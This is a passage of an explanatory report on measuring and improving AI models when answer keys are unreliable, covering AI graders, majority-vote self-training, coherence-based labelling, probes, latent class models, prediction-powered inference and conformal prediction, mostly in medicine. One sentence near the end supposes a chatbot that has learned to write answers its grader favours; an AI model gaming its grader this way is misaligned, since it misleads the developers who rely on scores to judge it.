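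### Making AI graders more reliable

Giving a grader reference answers that experts have written or verified is the best-supported remedy for its lack of knowledge. References help less with incomplete rubrics, because an answer can agree with the reference and still include false claims that nobody anticipated.

A panel of graders from different companies reduces the influence of any one grader's quirks. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reached a macro F1 of about 0.80 against human experts on medical and science answers. *ProfBench* describes a grading method that keeps bias between models from three companies to no more than 1%, for $12 per run. A developer can make overrating less likely by giving credit only when every panel member agrees. But panel members can make the same mistakes, as other AI labellers do.

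Developers can also use a panel kept out of training to decide when to stop training. For those who can't afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer calculates how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. It indicates when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

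Spot checks by experts can catch mistakes that AI graders share. For high-risk uses in finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating AI graders against examples that people have rated and having experts periodically recheck the graders' scores. After training, it makes sense for experts to focus on answers with unusually high scores and to judge each one as a whole before looking at the rubric. A developer can also use the experts' grades to correct the AI grader's average score.

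In medicine, one expert is not enough to check an AI grader's verdict on an answer. If the grader agreed with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another on HealthBench, a physician who checked 200 of its verdicts would reject about 45. Having two physicians check each verdict independently, then reviewing the verdicts both reject first, would make it easier to tell the grader's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between physicians.

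## Can a model learn from its own consistency?

Writing a rubric requires someone who knows what a good answer contains. Some researchers have tried to do without outside judgments by training a model on its own most consistent answers. They rely on the fact that mistakes often contradict one another, while true statements can't. If a model calculates a tax bill ten times and gets $4,200 six times and four other figures once each, $4,200 is probably right.

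### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the most common answer into a reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions in the test itself, without seeing the answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
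3. Each solution earns 1 point if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The updated model then votes again.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training for two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
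|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model scored almost as high as it did when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers. After training, a smaller Qwen model scored more than 20 points higher on AMC than a majority vote of its original answers, because its votes improved as it trained.

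At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of the total. If the true answer is 12 and the vote picks 15, a solution that ends in 9 still correctly earns 0 points. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It can't happen on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is a melanoma, because a wrong vote then makes every reward wrong.

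Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%). Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), with a limit of 3,072. Training cut this average to 624 and raised accuracy to 71.2%, so the model may partly have learned to write shorter solutions and state an answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge.

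### What voting does to a wrong belief

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each time. The chance that a majority of nine answers is right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

The vote is right 73% of the time if $p$ is 60%, but only 27% of the time if $p$ is 40%. Voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, and training on the result reinforces it further.

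Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, and $p$ is 60% on 700 of them and 40% on the other 300. The model's accuracy is 54%. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model gets those 300 questions wrong every time. Its answers no longer vary, so asking again won't reveal any uncertainty. If the 700 and 300 were swapped, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%, and a developer without an answer key couldn't tell the two cases apart.

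*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes in each round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using the votes just to rule out unlikely answers. This should help when the model is unsure, but it won't help when the model is confidently wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, as it can among separate labellers.

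### Searching for labels that fit together

A vote treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for consistency across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled cases}) - I$$

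The sum measures how predictable the labels are from one another. For each case $x_i$, the model assigns a probability to the label $y_i$, given all the other cases and their labels. If it assigns 90% to each of four labels, the sum is about −0.4, and if it assigns 50% to each, the sum is about −2.8. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. Without $I$, the search could score well by giving every case the same label.

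The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a case, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and changes any labels that now contradict one another. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can revisit earlier labels.

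Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
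| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The last row uses labels from one person per pair, and the test compares the models with the majority view of four people. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The results were so close to those of training on true labels that the researchers suspected the labels had leaked. They repeated the work from files without labels, and one researcher reproduced it with separate code.

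They also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. According to an AI grader, this assistant on average matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The method can't learn a standard that the model has no way to infer. In a deliberately impossible test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It found labels that fit the model's own idea of a good poem, and nothing in the poems indicated that the researchers were using a different one.

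### Looking for truth inside the model

Consistency can also help researchers read a model's internal states instead of its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's hidden states for both. It subtracts the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, so that the result doesn't just reflect which word is present. It then trains a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each hidden state into a probability, with the penalty

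$$\text{loss} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" statements. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The formula doesn't use any true answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. But the formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so someone still has to work that out. Wen and colleagues found the probe much less accurate than their own method on three tasks, even when they treated whichever end scored better as "true". Anthropic's AI agents later combined similar probes with weak labels while searching for better weak-to-strong methods.

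Critics object that other things besides truth flip when a statement becomes its opposite. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that many other prominent features would satisfy the formula equally well. Suppose every patient's file ends with the referring doctor's opinion. "The referring doctor would agree" is true of exactly one statement in each pair, so a probe could reach zero loss by detecting the doctor's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once the difference in wording is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

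### Coherent and wrong

Answers that fit together can also be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model trained only on medical writing from 1975 would probably have consistently given the same explanation. It would also have recommended antacids and rest and dismissed antibiotics as pointless, which fits that explanation. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. Comparing the model's answers with one another would not have revealed this.

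Wen and colleagues' method rejected popular misconceptions about as well as a model trained on true labels, so coherence evidently doesn't just favour whatever most people think. But writers have already corrected those misconceptions many times in the text that language models learn from. A model would find few corrections of a mistake that most doctors still make.

Defenders reply that these methods are meant to draw out what a model already learned in pre-training but doesn't reliably use, not to discover new facts. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give this reply a mathematical form. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. They argue that the "supervision" comes from the pretrained model,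 and that maximising coherence works when that model approximates well whatever produces the true answers. Their main theorem also assumes some true labels, and the case with none depends partly on a conjecture.

This reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. Models learn about melanoma largely from pathologists' writing, so the most coherent set of labels would probably follow pathologists' criteria and repeat their overdiagnosis. If the developer instead wanted to know which lesions would spread, the task would resemble the one with the poems.

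### Self-made labels in medicine

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared voted labels with true ones on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model trained on its own worked solutions, and the label that decided which were correct was either the true answer or the majority vote of the model's own answers.

| Model | Before self-training | With voted answers | With true answers |
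|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 38.1% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 49.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.5% | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Voting lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. But the conditions were favourable, because exam questions have settled answers and the models had first learned from 1,000 correct solutions written by a much stronger model.

Self-made labels did much worse in *Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which used them to choose medical questions for training. The paper tested four methods that rank questions by their likely training value, each of which needs an answer to every question. A 7-billion-parameter model then trained on the top 15%.

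| Ranking method | Ranked with model-written answers | Ranked with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| Fisher | 47.8% | 49.2% |
| LESS | 39.7% | 49.4% |
| LEAD | 34.0% | 50.3% |

Choosing questions at random gave 48.6%, so ranking them with model-written answers was worse than not ranking them. With LEAD, the trained model fell slightly below the untrained one, at 35.0%. The model was old (Llama 2), and the comparison didn't test whether voting would have produced better answers. But it shows that errors in pseudo-labels can do harm even when a developer uses the pseudo-labels only to select data.

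### Checking against an outside source

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write its own medical training questions but checked the answers against published sources. Starting from a real patient's record, the model searches a database of 57 million passages from research abstracts, textbooks and encyclopedias, and writes a question and answer based on what it finds. The system then searches for new passages and rejects the question if they contradict the answer. Next, the model answers the question without seeing any of the passages, and an AI grader compares its answers with the original answer. The system adjusts the difficulty so that the model is right about half the time.

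The test was to diagnose rare diseases in 2,452 hospital cases. A 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 42.1% after training on labelled cases, and to 51.6% after further training that added the self-made questions. When the further training used only the labelled cases, accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 13.3%. Taking a vote of five answers from the untrained model added only 1.4 points.

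The initial training on labelled cases mattered a great deal. Without it, the new questions raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 35.0%. The version that did best on rare diseases scored slightly lower than the untrained model on a broader test of medical tasks (0.280 against 0.291). The diagnoses treated as correct came from hospital codes, which US hospitals record largely for billing.

Checking against an outside source can still help, because the source can contradict the model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and confidently gives the wrong answer to 300. A vote among the model's own answers would accept all 1,000. If a search contradicts 200 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, removing those questions leaves 790, of which 87% have the right answer. A calculator or a computer program can check a tax bill in the same way.

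The check in *RSIMed* is lenient because it accepts a question when the evidence is inconclusive. In an audit, GPT-5.5 judged 84% of the accepted self-made questions valid, excluding those it was unsure about. The audit also relied on published references, so it could have missed any mistake they shared with the questions. For example, a search of medical textbooks in 1975 would have supported the mistaken belief that stress causes ulcers.

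Published sources also mostly contain general knowledge. A textbook can correct a wrong answer about how to treat alcohol withdrawal, but it can't show whether a particular patient would have woken from a coma or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

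## How can accuracy be measured without a reliable answer key?

Testers often have to score a model against a reference that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the reference is right 90% of the time and the model is right 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (85.5% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.5%), so the model scores 86%. A model that copied the reference would score 100%, although it would be right only 90% of the time.

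A tester who knows how accurate the reference is can correct the score, provided the mistakes really are independent. If $a$ is the measured agreement and $r$ is the reference's accuracy,

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{a + r - 1}{2r - 1} = \frac{0.86 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80} = 95\%$$

For the copying model, the formula gives an impossible 112.5%, which shows that the assumption is false. The assumption is also false for a model that shares only some of the reference's mistakes, but the formula can then give a plausible figure, so the error may go unnoticed.

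A flawed reference can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose the reference is wrong on 10 of every 100 cases, and two models are both right on the other 90. Of the 10 cases the reference gets wrong, model A gets 3 right and model B gets 6 right. B is more accurate (96% against 93%), but it scores lower when graded against the reference (94% against 97%) because it disagrees with the reference more often. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses in this situation.

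Even an AI grader that gives the right verdict on 85% of answers can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. The tester could therefore be sure which of two models is more accurate only if their scores differed by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by one or two.

### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

When the reference is a majority vote of experts, the tester can at least see from their disagreement which answers are less certain. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an expert's answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If a share $p$ of experts choose the majority label, they assume that another expert will choose it with probability $p$. Over $N$ such cases, that expert's expected accuracy is $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

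On 100 cases where 90% of experts agree, another expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80%. If only 60% agree, that chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. Random guessing averages 50% on both sets, so the expert's average lead over guessing shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10.

Rare conditions lower some scores further. If a share $m$ of the cases are positive, the expected F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

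With $p$ at 0.9, this is 0.90 when half the cases are positive but only 0.15 when 1% are, even though the expert is equally good in both tests.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the analysis on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. The majority vote of five radiologists set the label for each finding. Three other radiologists and several AI models then answered the same questions. The table lists the three radiologists' average F1 score first and the score for Google's Gemini 3 second.

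| Finding | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.76 | 0.93, 0.78 |
| Lung opacity | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.96, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.66 |

On support devices, the radiologists led by 22 points where the panel was unanimous and trailed by 3 where it split 3–2. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Part of the reason is that a 3–2 label depends heavily on which radiologists happen to be on the panel. If 60% of all radiologists would call a finding present, a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority about 32% of the time.

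The gap widens most for enlarged hearts, from 2 points overall to 35 points on unanimous cases. But only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes account for most of the 35-point gap. In plain accuracy, the radiologists scored 98% and Gemini 3 scored 91%. The support-device result is much more reliable because it comes from 345 unanimous X-rays, nearly half of them positive.

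Testing on cases where the experts disagreed also ranked two AI models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on those cases but worse on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of agreement whenever the experts themselves score low, which means below about 80% for yes-or-no tasks.

The researchers found a similar narrowing on about 200,000 mammograms, but that evidence is weaker. No independent doctor had read those images, so the researchers simulated one by drawing at random from the same labels used to set the answer key. The simulated doctor therefore scored 100% wherever the doctors who supplied the labels agreed.

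A dermatology study shows that grouping cases by expert agreement can reveal a problem hidden by the average. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a model on photographs from Stanford's clinics and from patients at home. The model counted as correct if its top three guesses included the leading diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists. Its overall accuracy was similar on both kinds of photograph, at 71–74%. On cases where all three panelists agreed, it scored 82% on clinic photographs and 72% on patients' own, while Stanford's dermatologists scored above 90% on both.

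Grouping by agreement can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. If all five radiologists missed a faint tumour, a model that spotted it would be marked wrong in the group with the most trusted labels.

### Scoring against many possible answer keys

A tester who doesn't want to divide the cases can instead check how much the score would change under other reasonable answer keys. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) did this with photographs of skin problems and a list of 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists gave ranked lists of diagnoses.

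The older method turns these lists into one label. A dermatologist's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3, and the condition with the most points becomes the answer. Stutz and colleagues convert the points into shares and then draw 1,000 random variations of them. Each variation has its own leading condition for every case, so each is a complete answer key. The model's adjusted accuracy is its average over all the keys:

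$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i^{(m)} \in C_i\big]$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's list of guesses for case $i$, $y_i^{(m)}$ is the leading condition in key $m$, and the bracket equals 1 when the list contains that condition.

For one lesion, the six dermatologists' main candidates were hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. Model A's three guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. If the answer key had listed only hemangioma, both models would have been counted as correct. B's guesses included each sampled key's leading condition at least 99% of the time, while A's did so 70% or 52% of the time, depending on which of two statistical methods generated the keys.

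The leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable answer keys, often more than the difference between two competing models. When Stutz and colleagues required models to name the two or three most likely conditions instead of only the most likely one, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

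The method needs a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. The higher the trust, the more alike the sampled answer keys are. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range. This is more honest than reporting a single figure, but it gives a hospital no definite answer when the best model depends on the setting. The method also assumes that the dermatologists' errors are independent, so it can't account for a condition that most of them mistake for another.

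A version that needs less computation skips the random sampling and calculates the AUROC directly from soft labels. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, rankings based on soft labels changed less than ordinary rankings when the researchers resampled the experts' opinions.

### Estimating accuracy from two imperfect tests

The methods described so far measure agreement with experts, but medical statisticians can estimate accuracy itself even when no test is fully reliable. Hui and Walter published a way to do this in 1980, a year after Dawid and Skene's method for the anaesthetists. Hui and Walter's method works with two tests in two groups of patients, while Dawid and Skene's needs at least three labellers when there is only one group.

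Take an AI system and a radiologist who each examine the same 10,000 patients at clinic A and another 10,000 at clinic B.

| Result | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 765 | 2,910 |
| Only the AI positive | 1,035 | 1,290 |
| Only the radiologist positive | 485 | 590 |
| Both negative | 7,715 | 5,210 |

There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each reader, and the share of patients with the disease at each clinic. Each clinic supplies three independent figures, because the fourth count follows from the total. That makes six equations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which used the method on blood tests, gives the one for two positive results:

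$$P(+,+) = Se_1\,Se_2\,p + (1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-p)$$

$Se$ and $Sp$ are each test's sensitivity and specificity, and $p$ is the share of the group with the disease. The counts in the table fit a disease rate of 10% at clinic A and 40% at clinic B. The AI then has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the radiologist has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. As with Dawid and Skene's method, the tester must assume the readers are better than chance.

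The method assumes that the disease is more common in one group than in the other, that each test works equally well in both groups, and that the tests' mistakes are independent among patients with the same true condition. The second assumption fails if clinic B is a specialist centre whose patients have larger, more visible tumours. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the third can fail when two tests measure the same thing or when both do worse on mild disease.

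The same table shows how badly shared mistakes can mislead. Suppose a fifth of the tumours are invisible to both readers, who respond to those patients exactly as they respond to healthy ones. If the true disease rates are 12.5% and 50%, the table's counts would be the same, but the AI's true sensitivity would be 74% instead of 90%, and the radiologist's would be 65% instead of 80%. The calculation treats the invisible tumours as healthy tissue, and nothing in the data reveals the error. An AI system trained on radiologists' labels is likely to share this kind of blind spot with them.

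Analysts can add terms for shared mistakes, but this gives the model more unknowns to estimate. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that leaving these terms out biased the results. It recommends including them for patients with the disease even when researchers only suspect shared mistakes. It also found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, on a pig disease, cautions that the answers always depend to some extent on the statistical model, but reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends such models for validating tests.

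### Correcting an AI grader with a small expert sample

Testers often have a few reliable labels from experts and a very large number from an AI grader. They can use the small expert sample to estimate the AI grader's average bias and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this and how to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

Imagine an AI grader that passes 90% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers to legal questions. Experts check 200 of the answers, chosen at random, and pass 82%. They reject 10% of the 200 that the grader had passed, and pass 2% that it had rejected. On this sample the grader is therefore 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. In symbols,

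$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

where $f$ is the grader's verdict (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), $y$ is the expert's verdict, $N$ is the number of answers that only the grader marked, and $n$ is the number that both marked. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1136}{200} + \frac{0.09}{10{,}000}} = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

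Here $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the grader's verdicts. The experts' 200 verdicts alone also give 82%, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

The 10,000 AI verdicts help correct for a random sample that happens to be easier than the full set. If the experts had passed 85% of their sample, and the grader had passed 93% of that sample but only 90% of the full set, that would suggest the sample was unusually easy. The correction would again give 82%, while the experts' figures alone would give 85%.

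The gain is modest in this example because the grader and the experts disagree on 12% of answers. If the grader wrongly passed 3% and wrongly rejected 1%, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, as if experts had checked about 700 answers. Unpredictable disagreement on individual answers limits the gain, while the grader's bias does no harm in itself because the method subtracts it. More AI verdicts would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from having only 200 expert checks.

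When a grader is poor, the correction can make the estimate less precise than the experts' verdicts alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a remedy that blends the corrected estimate with the experts' plain average. With the best weights and a very large number of AI verdicts, each expert label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In the legal example $\rho$ is about 0.54, and the 200 expert checks are worth about 280.

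Their main result is that a grader no more accurate than the model it is grading can save the tester at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it marks. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A hospital that wants to test the newest model with an older grader should therefore expect to pay for at least half of the expert checks it would have needed without the grader.

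*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with an older one that estimates the grader's error rates. In the legal example, the grader passes 97.6% of the answers that experts pass and 55.6% of those they reject. If a share $q$ of the answers is good, the grader should pass $0.976q + 0.556(1-q)$ of them. Setting this equal to 90% again gives a $q$ of 82%. A tester who reuses these error rates for a new chatbot assumes the grader will make the same kinds of mistake on its answers, which is doubtful if the chatbot has learned to write answers the grader favors.

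Testers can extend the correction beyond pass rates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people judge single documents but the score applies to a whole page of results. In every version, the sample the experts judge must be random, and the developer must not have tuned the grader on it. The method also relies on the experts' verdicts being right. If they all accept an outdated legal rule, the correction moves the estimate towards their mistake.

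### Estimates from unlabelled and synthetic cases

A hospital that wants to compare models on its own scans may have no expert labels. One way to estimate a model's accuracy without them is to use its confidence. Suppose a model was right on 85% of an older labelled set, and 85% of its answers there had a confidence above 0.7. If only 78% of its answers on the new scans exceed 0.7, the hospital estimates its accuracy there at 78%. This works if confidence and accuracy fall together, so it would fail if a new scanner made the model confidently wrong.

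In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out that the confidence threshold has to be set again for every model. Their system instead learns from a collection of models whose accuracy on many altered datasets is already known. It then predicts a new model's accuracy on unlabelled cases from how the model's behaviour changes between its training data and those cases. They built the system for database queries and ordinary photographs, where a developer can alter a case without changing the right answer. That is harder with medical scans, since a change in texture may be a sign of disease.

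Synthetic cases come with an answer key because whoever generates them decides the answers. Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, tested whether a hospital can use such cases to choose a model. Five public models that handle images and text answered questions on 85,021 synthetic and 26,085 real slices from lung scans. A program made the synthetic slices by placing artificial nodules, or small growths, in patients' scans and redrawing the image.

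The models ranked in nearly the same order on synthetic slices as on real ones for detecting a nodule and estimating its size, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For naming the lung lobe containing the nodule, the correlation was 0.80, and the best model on synthetic slices was never the best on real ones. The synthetic ranking may have been less reliable for this task because naming the lobe depends more on the surrounding lung than on the nodule.

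The 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. In three of the four versions of the detection task, a box or outline marked every nodule, so a model could do well by noticing the mark. On unmarked slices, the best model scored 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the five models estimated size much better than a trivial strategy. The synthetic nodules also copied the shapes of real ones from the same datasets. When Tushar and Rubin removed the copies from each dataset in turn, synthetic slices still identified the best detection model in 26 of 28 comparisons, but the best size-estimation model in only 19.

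Synthetic scans look useful for rejecting a model that can't do the task even on artificial cases. They are weak evidence of how accurate the chosen model will be on a hospital's own patients, and a good ranking can still put a poor model first.

### Giving a list of answers or deferring to a person

A deployed system can give a list of possible answers to each case instead of a single answer. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the length of each list so that a stated share of the lists, such as 90%, contain the right answer.

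Suppose a clinic has 199 cases with clean labels that the developer didn't use for training. For each case, the clinic records the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 180th value is 4%, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 4% for each new patient. A new case is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 places in the order, so the chance that its correct diagnosis makes the list is at least 180/200, or 90%.

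This holds even for a poor model, although its lists will be long. It requires the new patients to resemble the 199, and with that many labels the true rate will usually be within about four points of the target. The rate is an average over all patients. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 45% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%. A clinic that wants the same assurance for patients with dark skin needs a separate set of clean labels for them. If the labels are pathologists' opinions, the assurance is only that the lists will contain the diagnosis a pathologist would give at the target rate.

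Rikhye and colleagues also used lists of varying length, but without this formal guarantee. Their model added diagnoses until the combined probability passed a threshold, so most lists had three to seven. The lists contained the panel's leading diagnosis in 83–85% of Stanford cases, up from 71–74% when the model gave exactly three. Some of that gain comes from naming more conditions.

They also found that the mix of conditions at Stanford differed from that in the training data, with more skin infections, for example. Adjusting the model's probabilities using labels for a fifth of the Stanford cases raised its three-guess accuracy by 4 points on clinic photographs and 8 points on photographs taken by patients. A modest number of local labels can therefore be worth collecting even for a finished model.

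The other option is to defer, which means passing uncertain cases to a person. Tushar and Rubin choose the confidence below which the system defers by minimising

$$\text{error rate on answered cases} + \lambda \times \text{share deferred}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of deferring. If a system errs on 20% of cases when it answers everything, and on 12% when it defers the least certain fifth, the total is 0.20 without deferral. With deferral it is 0.22 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 0.16 if $\lambda$ is 0.2. The hospital has to choose $\lambda$, because it depends on how busy the radiologists are and how much harm a mistake does.

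The rule was to defer when the models often failed together. On plain synthetic slices, all four models that did better than chance missed the same nodules at least half the time, and no vote among them could have caught those nodules. But a confidence score based on the models' votes also has trouble with such cases, because models that all miss a nodule will agree that the slice is clear.

Deferral helps only if the person does better than the model on the deferred cases. When the chest X-ray panel split 3–2 on whether the heart was enlarged, the other radiologists matched the majority 66% of the time and Gemini 3 matched it 63% of the time. Sending those X-rays to one radiologist would gain little. A second scan or a specialist panel might help more, because it brings new information.

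Developers need clean labels both for the cases the system defers to a person and for those it answers alone. If people review only the deferred cases, the confident answers go unchecked and the hospital creates a new set of selective labels. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the cases the system answered alone. Showing that deferral improves decisions requires a better reference than the reviewing doctor's opinion, such as a biopsy or later follow-up.

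### What regulators ask for

In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers report sensitivity and specificity only when they have compared the test with an accepted reference standard. Otherwise, it recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The arithmetic is the same, but these names don't imply that the comparison test was right.

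The guidance also advises against a common fix, in which a manufacturer rechecks only the cases where the new test and the old one disagree, then recalculates the score. A model that copied the old test's errors would never disagree with it, so none of its cases would be rechecked and it would keep its 100% score. Rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agree as well would expose the shared errors.

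In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the standard, manufacturers should explain how much the clinicians' judgments varied and how disagreements were settled. The FDA also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after a device goes on sale. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it because the agency decides whether many devices can be sold.

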